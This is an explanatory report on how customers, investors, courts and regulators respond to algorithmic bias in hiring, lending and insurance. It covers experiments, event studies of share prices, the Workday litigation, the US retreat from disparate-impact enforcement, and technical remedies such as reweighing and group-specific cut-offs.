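The experiments are more informative because the researchers randomly assigned what each participant read. In one, 191 women read about Tech Specialist, an invented company with a biased recruiting algorithm. The scenario was inspired by Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. Women who read that the algorithm discriminated against women rated the company 2.53 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.55 among those who read that it favoured women.

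Both ratings are below the midpoint of 4, so the women thought poorly of the company even when the bias helped women. No group read about an unbiased algorithm, so we can't tell how much discrimination lowered the ratings.

The women also rated how much the algorithm relied on stereotypes such as "women are emotional". Their belief that it relied on stereotypes accounted for about 0.20 of the 1.02-point difference between the ratings. Most of the reaction therefore had another cause, perhaps simply that the algorithm had harmed women.

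The other three experiments varied both the direction of the bias and its cause. In one, 366 African American participants read about a hospital chain whose face recognition system made mistakes when letting new doctors into its buildings. Some read that unrepresentative training data caused the mistakes. In another, 380 African American participants read about a car insurer whose algorithm, in some versions, used proxies to set premiums. In the third, 422 women read about a university whose algorithm chose which courses to offer students, in some versions by using statistics about women as a group.

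| Average rating out of 7 | Against own group, with this cause | Against own group, without it | For own group, with this cause | For own group, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: unrepresentative data | 3.24 | 4.04 | 3.93 | 3.76 |
| Insurer: proxies | 1.81 | 2.34 | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| University: group statistics | 4.66 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 4.49 |

The hospital ratings measure willingness to recommend the chain, and the other ratings measure general attitudes. African American participants were less willing to recommend the hospital chain when unrepresentative data had caused the discrimination (3.24 against 4.04). Without that explanation, they were about as willing to recommend a chain whose system failed Black doctors as one whose system favoured them, and the difference (4.04 against 3.76) is small enough to be chance.

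The insurer's rating fell by about two points when it overcharged Black drivers, whatever the cause, and by another half a point when the cause was proxies. The university's rating showed no such drop. Averaged over both causes, women rated the university almost the same whether its algorithm disfavoured or favoured women, and they judged discrimination less harshly when it came from group statistics.

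The claim that affected groups turn against the firm therefore holds clearly for the employer and the insurer, but not for the hospital or the university. People may care more about a lost job or a higher bill than about a door that fails to open or a badly chosen list of courses, but the scenarios differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Customers' reactions to a biased algorithm depend partly on how it is explained, which is a practical problem because the same system can fit several descriptions. Suppose an insurer charges more in a mostly Black neighbourhood because drivers there have made more claims. It is using both a proxy for race and statistics about a group. Its customers may be angrier if a newspaper uses the word "proxy" than if the insurer talks about "historical claims", although their bills are the same. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti suggest that firms may reduce the backlash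 by explaining that an algorithm does not categorise people as humans do. They also worry that milder reactions to group statistics could make discrimination seem legitimate. A firm that measures only customers' anger could improve its explanation without reducing the harm.

### From opinions to purchases

The participants were paid volunteers on a research website and had no relationship with the firms. Saying they would not recommend a hospital had no consequences for them, while a real patient may have no other hospital nearby. They also answered just after reading the story, and their anger could fade before they next renewed a policy or applied for a job.

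These experiments did not include customers outside the affected group, who also contribute to a firm's revenue. If the affected group makes up 10% of customers and a tenth of its members leave, the firm loses 1% of its customers. It would lose more if other customers left in sympathy.

A firm can estimate how customers reacted to a report of bias by comparing renewal rates across groups. Suppose 80% of an insurer's customers in every group normally renew. After a report that its premiums are biased against Black drivers, 73% of Black customers and 78% of the rest renew. The renewal rate fell five points more among Black customers, and this difference is an estimate of their reaction. It is too low if the report also drove other customers away, and it could be wrong if a rival cut its prices in Black neighbourhoods that month.

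### Suspicion without proven bias: the Apple Card

Customers can also turn against a firm for bias that nobody has proved. The accusations against the Apple Card began in November 2019, when David Heinemeier Hansson posted that his wife's credit limit was much lower than his. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on hiring software, reports that she had also failed to get an increase, although her credit score was higher than his. Other couples reported similar differences. *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022) recounts that New York's financial regulator investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, and in 2021 found no evidence of sex discrimination in how the limits were decided. Women's limits could still have been lower on average, for example because of differences in income.

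The couples had reason to be suspicious, but they could not have found out themselves whether sex mattered. Spouses who share their money may still have different incomes, debts and credit histories in their own names, and a lender usually assesses each applicant separately. The couples would have needed to compare many women and men with similar records, and they did not have Goldman Sachs's records.

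*Algorithmic Fairness and Service Failures* models how suspicion of unfair algorithms spreads among consumers. In the model, regulators hold firms responsible for fairness but do not monitor it, so consumers judge firms by what happened to their friends. Under certain conditions, consumers see a firm with a fair algorithm as less fair than a firm with an unfair one.

A calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a strict lender refuses 30% of women and 30% of men, while a lenient one refuses 10% of women and 5% of men. Someone knows two women and two men who applied to the same lender. The result that would look most biased against women is that both women were refused and both men approved. If the decisions are independent, the chance of this is 0.3² × 0.7², or 4.4%, at the strict lender and 0.1² × 0.95², or 0.9%, at the lenient one. The strict lender produces this result almost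 five times as often, even though it refuses women and men at the same rate, because it refuses more people overall.

In the model, a watchdog can correct such mistakes. If it published each lender's refusal rates, customers would see 30% and 30% at one lender and 10% and 5% at the other. An honest firm therefore has a commercial reason to want outside checks. The Apple Card fits this argument only in part, because the regulator checked more than a year after the accusations had spread. Neither Narayanan nor Chinchankar reports how many people cancelled the card or decided not to apply, so the dispute doesn't show what suspicion costs a firm.

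### How an event study works

Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. It relies on the idea that a share price reflects the profits investors expect, so unexpected news that threatens those profits should lower the price quickly. The price also moves with the rest of the market, and an event study removes that part:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

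Beta (β) is how much the share usually moves, in per cent, when the market moves by 1%. Alpha (α) is its average return when the market does not move, which is normally close to zero for a single day. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. Chinchankar used 255 trading days that ended well before each event. If β is 1.5, α is zero and the market falls by 2%, the formula predicts a fall of 3%. If the share falls by 4% instead, its abnormal return is −1%.

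To judge whether news caused the abnormal return, researchers compare it with the share's normal fluctuations and check for other news on the same days. Even after these checks, a price reaction does not establish that the company's value changed, as the textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out.

### Did Amazon's recruiting tool cost shareholders 8%?

Narayanan reports that Amazon's share price fell by 8% between 9 and 11 October 2018, from $93.52 to $85.97 (adjusted for a later share split), and links the fall to the news about its recruiting tool. The timing fits, since Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, described the Reuters story in Fortune at 6am New York time on 10 October, before the stock market opened.

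But only 17 of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained value on 10 October, according to Wieczner's *Black Wednesday?* (2018). The index lost 5.3% over the two days, according to PBS NewsHour's *Global stocks climb following two days of sharp losses* (2018). The fall in the market as a whole therefore accounts for about two thirds of Amazon's 8% fall.

Amazon's shares also tended to move more than the market. Transport Topics' *Amazon Stock Stability Turns Perceptions of Investor Safety Upside Down* gives a beta of 1.21 for the five years to April 2018. The daily figures come from MPR News' *Dow industrials sink 831 points as tech companies plunge* (2018), Los Angeles Times' *Stocks drop again; Dow falls 545 points* (2018) and Jay (2018), in *Stocks rebound after two days of deep dives*, with Amazon's return on 11 October worked out from its closing prices. Leaving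 out alpha, the calculation is:

| | 10 October | 11 October | 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −3.3% | −2.1% | +1.4% |
| Predicted for Amazon (1.21 × market) | −4.0% | −2.5% | +1.7% |
| Amazon's actual return | −6.2% | −2.0% | +4.0% |
| Abnormal return | −2.2% | +0.5% | +2.3% |

The abnormal return over the two days that Narayanan considers was −1.7%, not −8%. By the end of the third day, it had risen to +0.6%.

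Even the −2.2% on 10 October is poor evidence of a reaction to the recruiting tool. Technology shares fell particularly hard, with Microsoft down 5.4% and Apple and Alphabet each down 4.6%. MPR News attributed the week's losses mainly to rising interest rates, and a strategist it quoted said Amazon's recent wage increases also worried investors. According to Chinchankar, the US Postal Service also proposed a 10% price rise on 10 October, which would have increased Amazon's costs.

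An abnormal return this small could also be due to chance. If Amazon's abnormal return typically varied by 1.5 percentage points a day, its two-day total would vary by about 2.1 points, which is more than the 1.7 points observed. The calculation does not rule out a small loss, but it removes the support for the 8% claim.

Narayanan makes a similar claim about the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, whose shares fell by 11% between 2 and 15 March 2022. The BBC was then promoting a documentary that covered three make-up artists who had lost their jobs partly because of an algorithm's assessment of their video interviews. Narayanan again does not subtract the market's movement, and other news could have affected the share price over those nine trading days. The women complained that the company had not told them how the assessment worked, so it is also unclear whether the case involved bias between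 groups.

### Event studies of AI incidents

Chinchankar, an undergraduate at the Wharton School, ran event studies of the Amazon story, the Apple Card accusations and Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had written about the dangers of language models. She found no consistent effect on share prices and concluded that market discipline is not enough to prevent bias.

Her method could easily have missed an effect, because for each incident she averaged the abnormal returns of the accused company and nine other large technology companies. If Amazon had fallen by 5% more than predicted and the other nine had moved exactly as predicted, the average would have been only −0.5%. The actual averages were −0.68% on 10 October and +1.83% the next day. These averages mostly reflect how technology companies performed relative to the market.

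The Apple test may also use the wrong date. Chinchankar dates the event to 19 November 2019, but the Washington Post had reported the accusations by 11 November. Unless her date is a misprint, she tested a day when the accusations had been public for over a week. Apple's share price rose slightly, from $65.04 on 8 November to $65.49 on 12 November, according to Narayanan, but Apple is so large that a dispute over one credit card might not have visibly affected its price. Goldman Sachs was not among the ten companies.

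*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found a far larger effect, an average abnormal loss of 21.04% across five US firms. The study covers AI incidents in general, not bias in particular. With only five firms, one very large loss can account for most of the average. For example, if one firm lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each, the average loss would be 21%. The figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how a finding of bias would affect a lender's shares.

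### What listed companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks in their filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions cover the harm that AI systems cause. They matched 1,901 AI incidents from public databases to the filings of the companies that had provided or used the systems. Two language models classified the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk, and human coders who checked samples mostly agreed with the classifications.

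In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. For discrimination, the share was between 55% and 64%. Companies rarely began disclosing a risk after bad publicity. Of the 82 discrimination incidents in which the company had not previously disclosed the risk, only one was followed by disclosure.

Disclosure has since become more common. The share of undisclosed incidents fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% from 2024 on, among those in which discrimination or toxic content harmed groups of people. That category excludes economic harm, so the improvement may not extend to biased lending, hiring or pricing. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a common shock after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is more likely to have caused the change than any single regulation.

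Companies that used a system they hadn't built had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had provided the system. Many employers and lenders buy their tools from vendors, so their shareholders may know little about the risk. Very large companies may also disclose less, perhaps because a single failure is small compared with their revenue. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

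A company can be counted as disclosing a risk even if it wrote only a general sentence about AI. Of the companies that disclosed a risk both before and after an incident, 88% left the passage unchanged or edited it without adding anything about that risk. An investor can learn from such a filing that bias is possible, but not which system is biased or how many customers the bias affects.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined companies' filings but not their costs, so they cannot tell whether companies left out a risk because it would cost them little or failed to report an expensive one. They cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, but companies that disclose could also differ in other ways.

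Allmendinger and colleagues argue that if companies leave out harms that cost them little, fines could make those harms matter to investors. But the legal scholar John Coffee, quoted by Chinchankar, wrote in 2021 that penalties "almost never result in a stock price decline" around the date they are announced. This could be because the fines are too small to matter to shareholders, or because investors had already expected them.

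## Legal liability for firms that use or sell biased tools

Courts and regulators can make a firm pay for bias even when its customers and investors overlook it. In the United States, someone who sues over a biased tool can argue that the firm discriminated intentionally (disparate treatment) or that the tool had an unjustified unequal effect (disparate impact), and each argument needs different evidence.

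Discrimination by software is intentional when someone writes a discriminatory rule into it. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant uncovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details.

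A learned model rarely contains such an obvious rule, and a firm's knowledge of a gap is not enough to prove intent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known lawsuit over hiring software, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because the plaintiff argued that the vendor knew about its tools' effects but gave no facts suggesting that it intended them.

Title VII forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The doctrine of disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent, comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Someone who proves only disparate impact can recover lost pay but not damages for distress or punitive damages, so the same disparity can cost a firm more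 if it was intentional.

### The three stages of a disparate impact case

Suppose a rejected applicant from group B sues over the résumé-screening tool that recommended 60% of group A and 45% of group B.

The plaintiff must first show that the gap is significant and that a specific practice caused it. The impact ratio of 0.75 helps her show that the gap is significant. But if the employer's driving licence requirement caused most of the gap, she has challenged the wrong practice.

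The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records showing that 80% of the people the tool recommended passed probation, compared with 60% of a trial group it had not recommended. An employer that has never checked whether the scores predict anything about the job has little evidence to offer at this stage.

The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Suppose 80% of the people hired using another model also pass probation, but that model recommends 57% of group A and 51% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.89. The employer would need a good reason for preferring the first model. The employer could not add points to group B's scores, because the 1991 law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex.

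### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to receive and screen applications, and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

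Workday first argued that it employs none of these applicants. Federal discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies. Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts that the court dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. The next month he filed a new version, arguing that Workday was its clients' agent.

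Judge Rita Lin accepted that theory in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring task to it, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet vendor would not be liable if an employer used its software to sort applicants by age and remove everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly did, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

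Her reasoning rested partly on a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor's clients don't know this, so they have no intent to discriminate. If the law did not cover agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting the agent theory, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

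In the 2024 order, Judge Lin concluded that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegations about biased training data, made a plausible claim. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order did not decide whether Workday is an agent or whether its tools are biased.

A hundred straight rejections are far from proof of bias. According to the plaintiffs' figures, which Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. Among a million people who each sent 100 applications, that would be about 370 people,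 and people with such a record are the most likely to sue. If the chance of an offer were only 2%, as it might be for popular jobs, 13% of people would be rejected all 100 times.

### The age claims and the fight over evidence

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 can choose to join. Workday had objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. She replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that everyone's claim shared the question of whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. The standard at this stage is low, and the only immediate effect is that the court approves a notice telling people about the case.

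One of the features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, but Judge Lin noted that the company had not explained why such labels were not an assessment of applicants. The complaint also refers to pymetrics, but Bommasani and colleagues' findings about that vendor do not show how Workday's tools perform.

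Workday also argued that the age law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Federal appeals courts in two other regions have agreed, but Judge Lin rejected the argument. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the court refused to let Workday appeal a ruling on this point before the rest of the case was finished. A higher court could still end the age claims later.

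The plaintiffs have struggled to get evidence about the tools. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Other firms now have a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers. But a firm that keeps its results secret will find it hard to use them in its own defence, even if, like Workday, it tells the public that it tests its products rigorously.

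### The June 2026 ruling and the position now

By 2026 other plaintiffs had joined Mobley and added claims under California's discrimination law. Workday argued that this law could not apply to people outside California seeking jobs elsewhere. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin disagreed, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday had not disputed designing, training and operating the tools there, according to HR Dive. If other courts follow this reasoning, a vendor may have to obey its home state's law for applicants everywhere.

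Judge Lin also let a claim about proxies for disability continue. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, says the software screened her out because of patterns in her record that came from medical leave and treatment. An employment gap could be such a proxy. The judge dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

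In September 2026 the plaintiffs suing Workday asked the judge to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that clients decide whether to switch them on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data does not include it.

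Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applications to any employer end that way, so an expert would have to compare rejection rates for similar older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers to test whether the features made a difference.

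The hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. If Judge Lin breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, which few people can afford to do over a job they did not get.

### Credit-reporting law and the Eightfold case

Two job applicants sued Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, in California in January 2026 on a claim that does not require them to prove bias. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person is likely to suit a job. They argue that this makes its output a consumer report, like a credit report or a background check.

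These allegations are unproven, and the main legal question is whether a score calculated for one employer counts as a consumer report. If a court decides that it does, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would apply. An employer would have to tell applicants about the report, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could then dispute mistakes. For a wilful violation, the law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss. A vendor that had scored a million people could owe at least $100 million, even if its scores were equally accurate for every group.

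The theory could also help people who suspect bias, because an applicant who sees the report can at least find out what the software recorded about them.

### The Meta layoffs and the problem of proof

Employees can find it just as hard to learn how a tool affected them. In 2026, 26 people sued Meta, alleging that it had used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off and had targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July, Judge William Orrick refused to stop Meta from completing the dismissals. He identified a basic obstacle for such plaintiffs: "they were not in the rooms where it happened", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026).

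His ruling concerned an emergency request, for which the employees needed strong evidence before they had seen Meta's records, so it does not establish that the tools were fair. The employees may never argue the case in open court, because they had signed agreements to settle disputes by arbitration, a private process in which they cannot join a class action or go before a jury. Arbitration is also confidential, so if one employee obtained proof that a system was biased, the next would have to start again.

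The legal scholar Sonia Katyal describes two further obstacles in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms often own their algorithms as trade secrets, which makes them hard to examine in court. People also may not know that they have missed an opportunity. When women complained in 2018 that employers had used Facebook to show job adverts only to men, their lawyer had trouble finding plaintiffs because the women who were excluded had not seen the adverts.

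These obstacles help explain why there have been few lawsuits even though surveys suggest that most large US employers use AI in hiring. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence that the tools are fair.

### What firms have paid in settlements

Three cases over automated decisions have ended in settlements with published terms.

| Company | Allegation | Payment | Required changes |
|---|---|---|---|
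| iTutorGroup (2023) | Software rejected older applicants for teaching jobs | $365,000 | New policies and training; invite rejected applicants to reapply if it hires in the US again |
| SafeRent (2024) | Tenant scores put Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers at a disadvantage | $2.275 million | No approve-or-decline recommendations on voucher holders for five years |
| Earnest (2025) | Student loan model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage | $2.5 million | Test models for unfair gaps and set up formal oversight of them |

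None of the three settlements is a finding of discrimination. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more. The settlements are also small for large companies. The EEOC said that iTutorGroup had rejected more than 200 qualified people, so its payment comes to less than $1,830 per person.

SafeRent, a vendor like Workday, scored prospective tenants for landlords and argued that the landlords made the decisions. In 2023, a federal judge let the housing discrimination claim against it go ahead. The renters said that the score relied on credit history but ignored the vouchers the government uses to pay much of their rent. A reviewer would recognise these as badly chosen inputs, because old debts are less useful for predicting whether a landlord will be paid when the government covers much of the rent.

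The Massachusetts attorney general brought the case against Earnest, a lender whose model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The attorney general said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The practice resembles statistical discrimination, except that it judges applicants by the average for their college instead of their racial group. Earnest settled in July 2025, when federal agencies were already abandoning such cases.

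### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

Federal agencies have carried out the policy against disparate impact in their own areas. The EEOC decided in September 2025 to close most of its pending disparate impact complaints. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the agency also withdrew two documents that were nearly 40 years old. It later moved to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove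 the doctrine from its lending rules, and the housing department moved in January 2026 to remove its own regulations on it. The Justice Department dropped its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025.

The most far-reaching step for employers was a legal opinion issued on 9 June 2026 by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on Title VII are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It still accepted a narrow form of disparate impact, writing that the doctrine "proscribes only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (quoted in Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

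The opinion would change all three stages of a case. The applicant from group B would have to show that the tool itself caused the gap, not some outside factor. The employer would only have to show that using the tool was reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose, in the Justice Department's summary, and would no longer need to prove that the tool was necessary. The applicant would then have to produce an equally effective alternative. A model that found 79 good workers where the employer's found 80 might fail that test, even if it nearly eliminated the gap.

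Lawyers disagree about which agencies must follow the opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* states that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies. Neither treats it as a court ruling. An earlier National Law Review article, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law.

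A court could still adopt the Justice Department opinion's reasoning. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that it should not, because the opinion misreads the statute and misdescribes how the standard of proof works (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). The opinion also interprets Title VII and concentrates on race, according to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), whereas the 15,000 people in the Workday collective are suing under the separate law on age discrimination.

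An employer that stops testing its tools for bias because the EEOC has lost interest is taking a legal risk. Rejected applicants can still sue, states can investigate, and a later administration can reverse the policy while old claims are open.

### State and European rules

Several states have strengthened their rules while federal agencies have pulled back. New Jersey adopted regulations in December 2025 that explain how disparate impact works under the state's own discrimination law, including for automated tools. Plaintiffs who sue under that law do not depend on how federal officials interpret Title VII.

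California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant to a claim. From January 2027, separate privacy rules require many businesses that use automated technology for important decisions to give notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

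An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion and similar decisions. It also bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these purposes. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's audit law also requires the results to be published.

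Laws of this kind can be unstable, as Colorado's has been. In 2024 the state passed an act requiring vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending, insurance and other important decisions. In 2025 it postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and in 2026 legislators considered proposals to replace the act.

The European Union's AI Act treats systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance as high-risk. Vendors of such systems must manage risks, check their data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Firms that use the systems must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee them and monitor how they work. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for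 a large firm. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Both the EU and Colorado timetables were under revision in 2026, so firms planning for either need to check the latest official text.

### Who pays: contracts and insurance

A vendor and a deployer can agree by contract which of them pays for a claim, but the contract cannot stop an applicant from suing either one. Employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring over to another company, as Judge Lin noted, and under the agent theory the vendor may be liable too.

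Contracts usually divide the cost through a capped indemnity, a promise by one side to cover certain losses of the other up to a set amount. Suppose an employer pays a vendor $100,000 a year, and the vendor promises to cover claims caused by its tool up to one year's fees. If applicants sue over the tool and the employer settles for $1 million, the vendor pays $100,000 and the employer pays the other $900,000.

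The vendor might pay nothing if it can blame the way the employer used the tool. Workday has argued that its clients choose which features to enable and make the final decisions, and the same argument would help a vendor just as much in an indemnity dispute. A deployer should therefore settle who is responsible for the cut-off, the training data and updates before it signs the contract. It also needs a right to the scores and outcomes by group, because it cannot test the tool or defend itself without them.

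Insurance may cover part of the remaining liability. Claims of job discrimination normally fall under employment practices liability insurance, and claims over a vendor's faulty product under professional liability insurance. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims related to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions would matter little to an employer with a traditional scoring model, because the model does not generate content and general liability policies usually already exclude job discrimination.

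The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy for managers and professionals. It excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. Such wording could leave a vendor without cover for the product it sells. Whether a particular firm has cover depends on its own policy, so it should read the exclusions at each renewal and ask the insurer in writing whether the policy would cover a claim over an automated hiring or lending decision.

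## Reducing bias and what it costs

A remedy for bias works only if it addresses the cause. A lender that knows too little about young applicants needs better information about them, while an employer whose records reflect its recruiters' prejudice needs different training labels.

### Changing the target or the data

If a model predicts the wrong thing, the firm should change the target. It can list the outcomes it records, train a model on each plausible one, and compare the groups on something that none of the models predicts. The maker of the hospital algorithm greatly reduced its bias this way. The finished model does not need race or sex as an input, which avoids the main legal difficulty with other remedies. But the new target can be biased too. If managers give men the best sales territories, an employer that switches from managers' ratings to sales figures will still favour men.

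If the records contain too little about some people, the firm can collect more, for example by asking applicants with thin credit files for proof of rent payments. It can also make trial loans to people it would normally refuse. More data of the same kind may not help, as Blattner and Nelson found when they gave minority mortgage applicants more weight in training. New data can also add bias, for example if landlords report missed rent more often for some groups than for others.

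### Changing how the model learns

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested eight technical remedies. One of them, reweighing, makes some training records count more than others, so that the outcome is no longer related to the group. The weight is the number of records there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The employer that hired 240 of 800 men and 30 of 200 equally qualified women hired 27% of applicants overall, which gives these weights:

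| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 240 | 216 | 0.90 |
| Men rejected | 560 | 584 | 1.04 |
| Women hired | 30 | 54 | 1.80 |
| Women rejected | 170 | 146 | 0.86 |

With these weights, the hiring rate in the training data is 27% for both sexes. Reweighing suits an employer whose recruiters were prejudiced, but it does not identify the women they wrongly rejected. If the recruiters hired only women without career breaks, the model will learn that preference from 30 records that now count almost double. Reweighing is also a poor choice when the outcome is a fact, such as a loan default, and not someone's judgement. If one group defaults more often, the model learns that it doesn't, and the lender makes more bad loans.

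A firm can instead penalise unfairness during training. The algorithm then looks for the model with the lowest total of

prediction error + η × gap between groups

where η (eta) is a number the firm chooses. Suppose one model is wrong about 20% of people and has a gap of 15 percentage points, while another is wrong about 21% and has a gap of 5 points. If η is 0.05, the totals are 0.2075 and 0.2125, so the algorithm picks the first model. If η is 0.2, they are 0.23 and 0.22, and it picks the second. Setting η is therefore a business decision about how much accuracy to give up, even if it looks like a technical setting.

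### Setting a different cut-off for each group

The most direct remedy is to change the cut-off without changing the model. Suppose a support programme has 100 places, and a model ranks people by how likely they are to need help. 100 people in group A and 80 in group B need help.

| | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: places, and people in need reached | 70 and 33 | 50 and 25 |
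| Group B: places, and people in need reached | 30 and 13 | 50 and 20 |
| Share of those in need reached, A and B | 33% and 16% | 25% and 25% |
| Places that go to someone in need | 46% | 45% |

Moving 20 places from group A to group B reduces accuracy only slightly because people near the cut-off in either group are about equally likely to need help.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied models in four real settings. These included a programme in Johnson County, Kansas, that could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, and a project on students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out. Without adjustment, the models reached people in need much more often in some groups than in others. The researchers set separate cut-offs for each group using data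 from one period and tested them on a later one. In all four settings, the gaps shrank substantially, and the share of places that went to people in need changed by no more than one percentage point.

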